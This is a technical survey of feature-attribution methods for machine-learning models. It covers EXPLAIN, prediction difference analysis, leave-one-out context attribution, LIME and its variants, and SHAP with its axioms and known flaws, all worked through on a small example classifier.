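To explain a whole model, EXPLAIN scores many instances, usually the training data, and averages the scores for each feature value. It averages positive and negative scores separately because they could otherwise cancel out. In the example, eight inputs have A2 = 0. For class 1, that value scores 0.5 in two of them, −0.5 in another two and zero in the other four. A single average would be zero, the same as for the irrelevant A4, while separate averages show that A2 = 0 supports class 1 in some inputs and opposes it in others.

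Robnik-Šikonja demonstrates this on a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from sex, age group (adult or child) and travelling class or crew membership. One passenger, an adult man in first class, had a predicted survival probability of 0.32 but survived. Being male lowered his predicted probability, travelling first class raised it, and being an adult had little influence. Thin bars above these scores show the average effects of the same values over all passengers. First class helped more on average than it did for this man, and being male could raise or lower the prediction.

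Over the whole dataset, sex had the strongest effect. Being female, being a child, and travelling in first or second class contributed mainly towards survival, and travelling in third class mainly against it. Errors in the individual scores carry over into these averages. If many instances have two sufficient reasons for their class, the averages understate how important the features involved are to the classifier.

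### Prediction difference analysis for images

In an image, neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so both weaknesses of the 2008 method matter: it hides one feature at a time, and it draws replacement values without regard to the rest of the instance. A red pixel hardly ever appears in the middle of a clear blue sky, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) illustrates the second point. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method, under the name prediction difference analysis, by hiding patches of pixels and filling them with values that fit their surroundings. With their usual settings the procedure is as follows:

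1. Choose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the larger patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the pixels in the border.
3. Classify the ten altered images and average the probabilities of the class in question.
4. Calculate the weight of evidence between the original probability and this average, and add it to the score of every pixel in the patch.
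5. Repeat for every position of the patch, then divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

The resulting map shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. Filling patches to fit their surroundings is a form of conditional removal, so a pixel scores highly only if the classifier uses it and its neighbours do not predict it. In one comparison, random patches from other images made easily predictable pixels around a saxophone look important, while fitted patches did not.

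Hiding a single pixel measurably changed the prediction, though Zintgraf and colleagues had expected no effect. The signs of such small effects were hard to interpret, while hiding very large patches blurred the map. The team also used the method to show which pixels activate a given unit inside the network, and applied it to the scores that the network converts into probabilities. For a photograph of elephants, the score maps looked alike for three kinds of elephant, but the probability maps differed and showed that the network used the ears to tell the three apart.

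The method needs far more computation for images than for tables of data. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for the patch, so trying ten replacements at each takes more than 460,000 calls to the classifier. Explaining one image took about 20, 30 or 70 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on which of three networks classified it.

They also explained a classifier that separates brain scans of 100 HIV patients from those of 70 healthy people. Its accuracy on a balanced set was 69.3%, and they did not claim that the maps were medically valid. They judged the maps for both photographs and scans by eye, which can show that a map looks plausible but not that it matches what the network computed.

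Hiding patches instead of pixels helps only if a single patch covers all the redundant evidence. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, took a photograph of two zebras and removed a head or part of a body. None of the removals changed the probability of "zebra" by as much as 0.01 in any of five well-known networks, because the remaining stripes were enough, so each removed part would get a score near zero. This is a single photograph, but the networks differ considerably in design. In another image, the method marked the grass around a tiger as relevant. Gu and Tresp suspect the same cause, since removing part of the tiger changed little and made the small effect of the background stand out.

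Their alternative keeps one feature, removes all the others, and divides the resulting loss of probability equally among the removed ones. On a classifier that outputs the largest of three yes/no values, the input (1,1,0) gets scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while the original method gives three zeros.

Equal division avoids the missing explanation but can give credit to an irrelevant feature, as the example classifier shows. For (0,0,1,0) and class 0, keeping only A1 leaves the probability at 1, while keeping only A2, A3 or A4 lowers it to 0.75. Dividing these losses equally gives A1 a score of 1/4 and each of the others 1/6. The explanation is partly false because the irrelevant A4 scores as much as A2 and A3.

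### Leave-one-out scores for language models and forecasts

Language model researchers call the same idea leave-one-out. The features are passages in the model's input, and a passage's score is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when that passage is deleted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the difference of log-probabilities, which has the same form as EXPLAIN's information difference. Deleting a passage is easier than hiding a table entry, because a language model can run on a shorter text and needs no replacement values. With long texts, even one call per passage takes a lot of compute, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate all the scores at once.

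Context attribution has the same problem with redundancy. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses the scores to decide whether an answer came from the supplied text or from what the model learned in training. If no passage has a positive score, the procedure attributes the answer to training. This could happen even when the text contains the answer twice, since deleting either copy leaves the other.

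*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports such a collapse for teams of language-model agents when every agent has an identical clone. Even in an ordinary test case, where the reference method credited three roles with 3, 11 and 0 points, leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. The loss can also be partial. If a forecasting model averages two copies of a signal, hiding one copy causes a quarter of the squared error that hiding both would cause, so the two scores add up to only half the error from hiding both. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found that scores of this kind understate the importance of interchangeable inputs in time-series forecasts, and that rankings based on Shapley values better predicted which inputs would worsen the forecasts most if removed.

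Leave-one-out scores remain attractive because they take little computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which removes unhelpful passages from a language model's input, tried both these scores and Shapley values. It found leave-one-out less accurate and less robust, but a reasonable choice when computation is limited.

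## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

EXPLAIN overlooks features that can substitute for one another because it never changes two at once. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many features at random and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs. This surrogate model approximates the classifier near one instance, and its coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a classifier that separates two classes by a winding curve. A straight line can closely follow a short stretch of the curve, though not the whole of it.

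### The procedure

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity". To explain its output for one post, LIME takes these steps:

1. Translate the post into parts that a person can understand, in this case its words.
2. Create N altered copies of the post, each of which keeps a random selection of the words. The size of the selection is random too.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
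4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
5. Select at most K words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words.
6. Report the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence raises the probability.

The classifier itself may use less readable inputs than words, such as lists of numbers that encode the words' meanings. In an image, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out a patch to remove it. In a table, a part is a range of values in a column, such as "age between 30 and 45".

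Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an instance x as the solution of an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

G is a family of simple models, f is the classifier's probability for the class, and π_x(z) is the closeness of an altered input z to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For linear surrogates they use

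L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²),

where z′ records with ones and zeros which parts are present in z. D is a distance, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. How closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier near x is its local fit, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity.

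For linear models, Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME selects K parts with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then computes their coefficients by weighted least squares. The running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the classifier. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a neural network that classifies images, took about ten minutes.

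The newsgroup classifier, a support vector machine, classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to "Atheism". The classifier had learned a quirk of the data collection that could not be seen from its accuracy.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no combination of image patches explains the label. A linear surrogate also fits badly if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the instance, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a program can estimate how well the surrogate fits locally from the samples and show this estimate to the user.

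### How the software handles tables

The 2016 paper describes LIME for text and image classifiers. The accompanying Python package also explains classifiers of tabular data. Since it cannot leave a table entry empty, it draws replacement values from summaries of the training data.

By default, the LIME package divides each numerical column into four intervals at its quartiles. For every sample and every column, it picks an interval at random and then a value within it. The surrogate's input for that column is 1 if the value lies in the same interval as the instance's own value and 0 otherwise. For categorical features, including yes/no features, the package draws values as often as they occur in the training data. It draws each column separately, so this is marginal removal.

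The kernel differs as well. According to the source code in *lime tabular*, the module for tables, the weight is the square root of the one in the paper:

π = exp(−D²/(2w²)),

where w is the width and, for intervals and categories, D² is the number of features that changed. The documentation of the LIME package gives a default width of 0.75√d for a table with d columns, a default of 5,000 samples, and ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on squared coefficients, as the default fit. If the user turns the intervals off, the package draws numerical values around the column's mean and not around the instance, unless the user sets another option.

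Because the default width grows with √d, a sample that differs from the instance in every column has a weight of exp(−1/(2 × 0.75²)) = 0.41, however many columns there are. With four intervals per column, a typical sample differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. The kernel therefore weights near and far samples similarly, so a default explanation for tabular data describes the classifier's behaviour over much of the data.

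### The example classifier at different widths

In the example classifier, each feature has two equally likely values, so half of the samples keep a given feature's value. Weighting raises this share because each changed feature multiplies a sample's weight by r = exp(−1/(2w²)). The weighted share is q = 1/(1 + r), which approaches 1 as the width w shrinks and 0.5 as it grows.

The weighted samples keep or change each feature independently of the others. In a plain weighted fit without a penalty, a feature's coefficient is therefore the average output of the samples that keep its value minus the average output of those that change it. For the instance (1,0,0,1) and class 1:

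- If A1 keeps its value, the output is 1 when A2 and A3 both keep theirs or both change, which has probability q² + (1−q)². If A1 changes, the output is 0. The coefficient of A1 is q² + (1−q)².
- If A2 keeps its value, the output is 1 when A1 and A3 keep theirs too, with probability q². If A2 changes, the output is 1 when A1 keeps its value and A3 changes, with probability q(1−q). The difference is q(2q−1), and A3 has the same coefficient.
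- A4 has a coefficient of 0.

For (0,0,1,0) and class 0, the same reasoning gives 2q(1−q) for A1, (1−q)(2q−1) for A2 and for A3, and 0 for A4.

| Width w | q | (1,0,0,1): A1 | (1,0,0,1): A2, A3 | (0,0,1,0): A1 | (0,0,1,0): A2, A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 (default) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

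Published software uses all of the first three widths. DIANNA, a package that wraps LIME, sets the width for tabular data to 25. The *gaussian_kernel* function in the R package localModel divides the weight by e for each changed feature, which corresponds to a width of 0.71. Two people who explain the same prediction with different packages could therefore disagree about whether A2 and A3 matter.

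At a large width, only A1 appears to matter for (1,0,0,1), because the fit covers all 16 inputs almost equally, and across them A2 and A3 are informative only together. At a small width, most samples change at most one feature, and the coefficients of A1, A2 and A3 become almost equal. This describes the instance better, since changing any one of the three features would change its class.

For (0,0,1,0), a small width makes the explanation worse. A sample must differ from this instance in at least two features to fall outside class 0. As the width shrinks, such samples lose their weight and all the coefficients approach zero, which was EXPLAIN's result for this instance. So a width that suits one instance can fail for another instance of the same classifier.

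The package also returns two values that can reveal a poor fit, which the coefficients alone do not show. One is R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the other is the surrogate's own prediction for the instance. For (1,0,0,1) at the default width, R² is 0.32 and the surrogate predicts 0.56, although the classifier outputs 1. At a width of 0.48, R² is 0.80 and the surrogate predicts 0.96.

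### SP-LIME: choosing instances that represent the model

To judge a whole model, a user needs to see more than one explanation but has time for only a few. SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick") selects B instances whose explanations together cover the important features. It first explains every instance in the dataset and stores the absolute values of the coefficients in a matrix W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. It then gives feature j the importance

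I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and looks for the set V of B instances with the highest coverage, which is the sum of I_j over all features that appear in at least one of the selected explanations.

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one instance at a time, choosing the one that raises coverage most. This greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. Most of the computation goes into generating the explanations. Explaining 1,000 instances with 5,000 samples each takes five million calls to the classifier.

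The coverage rule suits text better than tables, because each document contains only a small part of the vocabulary, while every instance in a table has a value for every feature. In the example at the default width, the coefficients of A1, A2 and A3 are nonzero for all 16 instances, so any single instance covers everything and the choice of a second one is arbitrary. Coverage also ignores signs, because W contains absolute values. Once SP-LIME has selected an instance in which A2 = 0 supports class 1, an instance in which A2 = 0 opposes class 1 adds nothing to the coverage.

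### The simulated experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that sorted 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. In each dataset, they used 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. Each explanation had at most ten words, and LIME drew 15,000 samples for each one. They compared LIME with a random choice of words and with two other methods. The greedy method removes the most influential words one by one until the predicted class changes. The Parzen method approximates the classifier over the whole dataset with a smooth function and ranks words by how steeply this function changes.

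The first experiment used logistic regression and decision trees, each restricted to at most ten words for any review, so the researchers knew which words a correct explanation should contain. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average, for both classifiers and both datasets. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single word often leaves a tree's output the same. EXPLAIN has the same weakness. LIME's result is good evidence that it finds the right words in small models, but the measure does not cover the size or sign of the coefficients.

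In the second experiment, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then had to identify the untrustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. With LIME or Parzen, the user removed the untrustworthy words from the explanation and checked whether the approximate prediction changed. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100, across four kinds of classifier and both datasets.

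| Method | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Parzen | 81.7 | 94.3 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Random | 14.2 | 14.8 |

The rule for the last two methods puts them at a disadvantage. Because they do not estimate how much each word contributes, the simulated user distrusted a prediction if its explanation contained any untrustworthy word. The probability that ten randomly chosen words include no untrustworthy ones is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the user rejected nearly everything. Parzen is the fairer comparison, and LIME was better than Parzen for every classifier, though by only about two points for random forests.

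The third experiment tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user looked at a few explanations from each forest, marked the artificial words in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked words. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did. SP-LIME's advantage over picking instances at random was clearest when the user saw only a few instances.

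This user always recognised artificial words. The experiment shows that the explanations contain the information needed to choose the better model. The paper's studies with people test whether they can find that information.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's samples are random, so its coefficients vary from run to run, but they settle down as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the values they approach for the package's default treatment of numerical columns, leaving out feature selection and the penalty. Let z_j be 1 if a sample stays in the instance's interval of feature j, and let E_π be an average weighted by the kernel. Their formula is equivalent to

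β_j = E_π[f | z_j = 1] − E_π[f | z_j = 0].

With p intervals per column, the weighted share of samples that stay in the interval is 1/(1 + (p−1)·exp(−1/(2w²))). The results for the example classifier correspond to p = 2.

A feature that the classifier ignores, such as A4, gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. If the classifier is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's function. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so a random forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

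For a linear model, which is the easiest case, the result is less satisfactory. If the model multiplies feature j by λ_j, the coefficient approaches

β_j = λ_j · (m_own − m_others),

where m_own is the mean of the sampled values in the instance's interval and m_others is the average of the means of the other intervals. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance with the value 1. With four intervals, m_own is 2.5 and m_others is −0.83, so β_j is 3.33λ_j. With five intervals, the instance falls into the middle one, both means are zero, and the coefficient vanishes however large λ_j is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four intervals to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

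The formula also shows that the coefficient's sign reflects the effect of being in this interval instead of another, not the effect of increasing the feature. For an instance with the value −1, four intervals give −3.33λ_j, although the model responds to the feature in the same way. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier analysis, already advised against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

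All instances in the same combination of intervals get the same explanation, whatever the classifier does inside those intervals. Two almost identical instances on different sides of a boundary may get quite different explanations. The kernel has a related flaw, since its weights depend on how many features have left their interval and not on how far they have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function that is flat except for a single bump. For an instance far from the bump, where the tree's output is flat, LIME still gave a large coefficient to a feature if the instance and the bump fell into the same interval of that feature. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because chance alignments are then rarer.

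Width has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model, but it can reverse their sign for a nonlinear one, as happened with one feature of a model trained on wine quality data. Garreau and von Luxburg also state that all coefficients go to zero as the width does. That cannot hold in general for a fit without a penalty, because their formula for linear models does not contain the width, and the example's coefficients for (1,0,0,1) approach 1. The ridge penalty, which they kept in their experiments, more likely caused the vanishing coefficients they observed. In the example at a width of 0.2, the roughly 312 samples out of 5,000 that differ from the instance only in A1 have a total weight of about 0.001, while the penalty constant is 1. The penalty therefore outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients to zero.

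### Choosing the width and reducing the noise

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which avoid the range where coefficients vanish or change sign, and they consider the default width satisfactory. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that larger widths hardly changed the explanations of linear models. But when features interact, a large width can remove relevant features from the explanation. In the example, the coefficients are very stable at a width of 25, but A2 and A3 have disappeared from the explanation even though the prediction depends on them.

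Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME's parameters by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on data held back from the fit. This can find a width that works well on average, but different instances need different widths. A user can at least repeat an explanation at several widths. If a coefficient changes sign or rank, the explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and any report of the result should include the width.

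Small widths also make the explanation noisier. In the example with 5,000 samples, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.01 at the default width. At a width of 0.48, most samples have very little weight, and the 5,000 samples are equivalent to only about 700 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size falls far more with more features. For 20 yes/no features and q = 0.9, the neighbourhood consists mainly of inputs with about two changed features, but on average only one of 5,000 random samples changes two features or fewer.

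Taking more samples helps but requires more calls to the classifier. A better remedy is to draw the samples near the instance. If each sample keeps each value with probability 0.9 and all samples count equally, the coefficients approach the same limits as before and no sample is wasted. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and US-LIME among the variants that change the sampling to improve the explanations. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), US-LIME selects samples close to both the instance and the classifier's decision boundary. That review reports that US-LIME and another variant, ALIME, have better local fit and more stable explanations than the usual baselines, but that dense sampling can make LIME much slower.

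### Variants of 2025 and 2026

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, sorts LIME's problems into those of locality, local fit and stability, and notes that solving one can make another worse. Poor local fit can come from samples that are too far from the instance being explained or from a surrogate that is too simple, and better sampling addresses only the first cause.

Many of LIME's random samples may lie far from any decision boundary. ABLE instead fits its local linear model to adversarial pairs, which are pairs of similar inputs that the classifier puts into different classes. These pairs mark where the boundary runs, so the model describes what would change the class.

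*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws samples from a ball around the instance and fits a piecewise linear regression model, whose slope can change at chosen points. The paper compared HF-LIME with LIME and another variant, LEMON, on several datasets, using naive Bayes, random forest and neural network classifiers. At LIME's default width, HF-LIME had a significantly lower error in every comparison. Some of this gain may come from the smaller neighbourhood, since most classifiers are easier to approximate over a shorter distance.

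*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree trained by gradient descent, as neural networks usually are. On a dataset of California house prices, the tree's local fit was 0.960, compared with 0.297 for the linear surrogate. The tree also had the best fit on most of the other datasets, but its fit stayed below 0.9 on two small ones, about irises and breast cancer. The linear surrogate's stability scores were often close to the maximum of 1, so getting the same explanation on every run doesn't show that a surrogate imitates the model well.

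A tree can also express rules that a linear surrogate cannot. For the example classifier, a tree that tests A1, then A2, then A3 reproduces the rule exactly, including the comparison between A2 and A3, and is still easy to read. With more features, a closer fit usually requires a larger, less readable tree.

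## SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley values

EXPLAIN gives both inputs of the expression (1 OR 1) a score of zero, because either 1 is enough on its own. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this case to argue that a method must hide every combination of values, not just one value at a time. Their method, IME, divides the prediction among the features with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the same formula, with an added argument that no other division is acceptable.

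### Feature values as players in a game

A cooperative game has a set N of n players. Any subset of the players is a coalition, and a function v assigns each coalition a worth, which is zero for the empty coalition. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the worth of the full coalition, v(N), among its members.

In IME the players are the feature values of the instance, and a coalition S is a set of values that an observer knows. Its worth is the amount by which this knowledge moves the expected output:

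Δ(S) = E[f | the values in S] − E[f].

IME averages over all possible values of the unknown features and counts every combination equally, whereas EXPLAIN weights values by their frequency in the data. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. To picture this, reveal the feature values one at a time in a random order, and note how far the expected output moves when feature i has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of this movement over all n! orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

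For (1 OR 1), the expected result is 3/4 when both values are unknown. Whichever value is revealed first raises it to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is revealed first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive these numbers in a second way, from interactions. The interaction term I(S) is what a coalition contributes beyond the terms of all its smaller subsets:

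I(S) = Δ(S) − Σ I(W), summed over all W that are smaller subsets of S.

The method divides each coalition's term equally among its members, and the two researchers prove that the resulting totals are the Shapley values. In (1 OR 1), each value alone has a term of 1/4 and the pair has a term of −1/4, because the two contributions overlap completely.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing v(N) satisfies four axioms. Each has a meaning for explanations:

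- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N). The contributions in an explanation therefore add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. Features with the same influence on the output get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. So does a feature that never moves the expected output.
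- Additivity: in the sum of two games, a player's share is the sum of the shares from the separate games. Explanations of a random forest therefore average over its trees, as LIME's do.

If EXPLAIN removes features in the same way as IME, its probability differences also satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity. The two methods then differ only in that EXPLAIN violates efficiency. Its scores for (1,0,0,1) added up to 1.5 instead of 0.75, and those for (1 OR 1) add up to 0 instead of 1/4.

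### The two instances

For (1,0,0,1), the example classifier outputs 1, which is 0.75 above its average output of 0.25. The table shows where this excess comes from. A4 has no row because it adds nothing to any coalition.

| Features known | Expected output | Δ | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A2 alone, or A3 alone | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 with A2, or A1 with A3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
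| A2 and A3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The three remaining terms, for A1 alone, for the pair (A2, A3) and for the trio (A1, A2, A3), are each 1/4. A1 gets all of its own term and a third of the trio's, or 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. A2 and A3 each get half of the pair's term and a third of the trio's, or 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24. A4 gets 0, and the total is 3/4.

The instance (0,0,1,0) has an output of 0, which is 1/4 below the average. Knowing that A1 = 0 rules out class 1, so A1 has a term of −1/4. Knowing that A2 and A3 differ also rules it out, so that pair has a term of −1/4. Knowing all three values still lowers the output by only 1/4, so the term for all three together is +1/4, which cancels the double counting. The Shapley values are −1/6 for A1, −1/24 for A2 and for A3, and 0 for A4. For class 0 the signs are reversed. EXPLAIN gave four zeros for this instance, while IME's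 values reflect both reasons and give more weight to A1, because its value rules out class 1 by itself.

The original terms cannot be recovered from the final numbers. A model that added 1/3, 5/24 and 5/24 to its average would get the same explanation for (1,0,0,1), even though its features would not interact. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko left a method for highlighting the most important interactions to future work.

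They also applied IME to trained models. In one artificial dataset, the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth has the value 1. The explanations showed that naive Bayes and a set of boosted decision trees had both learned the role of the fifth feature, but naive Bayes had not learned the comparison between the first two and misclassified the instance being explained. On a dataset of pure noise, IME assigned sizeable contributions to meaningless features because the support vector machine it was explaining had overfitted.

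### What Lundberg and Lee added

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a model in its own right. An additive feature attribution method is one whose explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where z′_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They placed six existing methods in this class. One is LIME. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards through a neural network. The remaining three already used Shapley's formula, including the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. GoldenEye does not belong to the class, because it returns groups of features instead of a number for each.

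They then set three conditions:

- Local accuracy: when all the features of the instance are present, g gives the same output as the original model.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution does not fall.

Their theorem states that, for a given way of removing features, the Shapley values are the only explanation in the class that meets all three conditions. Missingness has no effect in an ordinary table, where every feature is present, so the other two conditions alone determine the explanation.

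SHAP values are the Shapley values of a game in which the worth of a coalition of features is the expected output given those features' values, minus the overall average output. For the example classifier, they equal IME's values because the features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. The 2017 SHAP paper introduced the uniqueness argument and faster ways to estimate the values.

By this theorem, LIME must violate local accuracy or consistency. In the example it violates local accuracy, because its surrogate at the default width predicts 0.56 for an instance for which the classifier outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its weights follow a specific formula instead of a freely chosen kernel. This gives the methods a common form, but their purposes still differ. LIME's surrogate is meant to follow the classifier over a neighbourhood,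 and a surrogate that is exact at the instance may fit the rest of the neighbourhood less well.

### The missing condition

The theorem is false as stated. Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young, which derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and a game-theoretic version of consistency. They claimed that symmetry follows from the other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample, a rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes in the prediction. For (1,0,0,1) and the order A1, A2, A3, A4, this gives 1/4, 0, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 0.75. The rule meets all three of the theorem's conditions, yet A2 and A3 get different values although they play the same role in the classifier.

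In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) identifies two further faults. First, the 2017 paper prints the Shapley formula with the wrong weights, so in one small case with a missing feature the values add up to 1 instead of 2. Second, symmetry conflicts with missingness when it is stated for all features. If an absent feature would have had the same influence as a present one, missingness gives the absent feature zero, and symmetry then gives the present one zero too, even when the output has changed. Van Batenburg restricts symmetry and consistency to present features, corrects the weights, and proves that the theorem then holds.

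Some researchers reject the consequences of symmetry, though most users would accept symmetry itself. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a feature that duplicates another. If we add an exact copy of A1 to the example classifier and draw replacement values that fit the known features, knowing one copy reveals the other. For (1,0,0,1), A1 then falls from 0.333 to 0.146 and its copy also gets 0.146, while A2 and A3 each rise from 0.208 to 0.229. An auditor who counts the copy as a separate feature would report different numbers from one who does not, although the predictions are identical.

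*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a remedy that drops symmetry and allows only some of the orders, such as those in which a cause comes before its effects. If the copy derives from A1 and all permitted orders count equally, the copy gets zero and A1 gets 0.292. The method needs knowledge about causes, and Kumar and colleagues consider the results' sensitivity to this knowledge a significant limitation.

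### One theorem, many Shapley values

Even the corrected theorem takes the game as given. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have turned the same model into many different games, each with its own Shapley values. One common choice replaces absent features with those of a fixed instance, the baseline. For (1,0,0,1), the example classifier gives the following results:

| Point of comparison | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
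|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline (0,1,0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline (1,1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 inputs | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 0 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms for its own game, but the rows explain different things. The first explains why this instance gets a higher output than (0,0,0,0), from which it differs only in A1 and A4. As Kumar and colleagues mention, the average has its own drawback because it may not correspond to any possible case. In the example, no input gives the classifier an output of 0.25.

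The user must also choose which output to explain, a problem that *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises for logistic regression. Take a model with two independent, equally likely yes/no features and log-odds of −1 + 4x₁ + 2x₂. For the instance (1,1), the Shapley values of the log-odds are 2 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicted label is x₁ OR x₂, so the Shapley values of the label are 1/8 and 1/8. The first feature is therefore twice as important as the second when the user explains the log-odds, but equally important when the user explains the label.

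A property of the game may not hold for the model, either. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function x + y, which treats its two features alike. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 or 2, with x equal to 2 in 90% of the data and y in 50%. An instance where both are 2 then gets 0.1 for x and 0.5 for y. These values satisfy the symmetry axiom for the game, but a reader who knows only that axiom might conclude that the model favours y.

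Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. The axioms include linearity, dummy and symmetry. They also require that changing a feature's units leaves its value the same, and that raising a feature never lowers its value if the model's output never falls as the feature rises. Replacing this last requirement with a proportionality rule makes Integrated Gradients the only solution. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the instance. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0,0) and an instance of (5,1), Baseline Shapley divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

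The user still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this useful. For a rejected loan applicant, for example, the user can pick a baseline that shares her age and other unchangeable features, so that only features she can change receive attribution.

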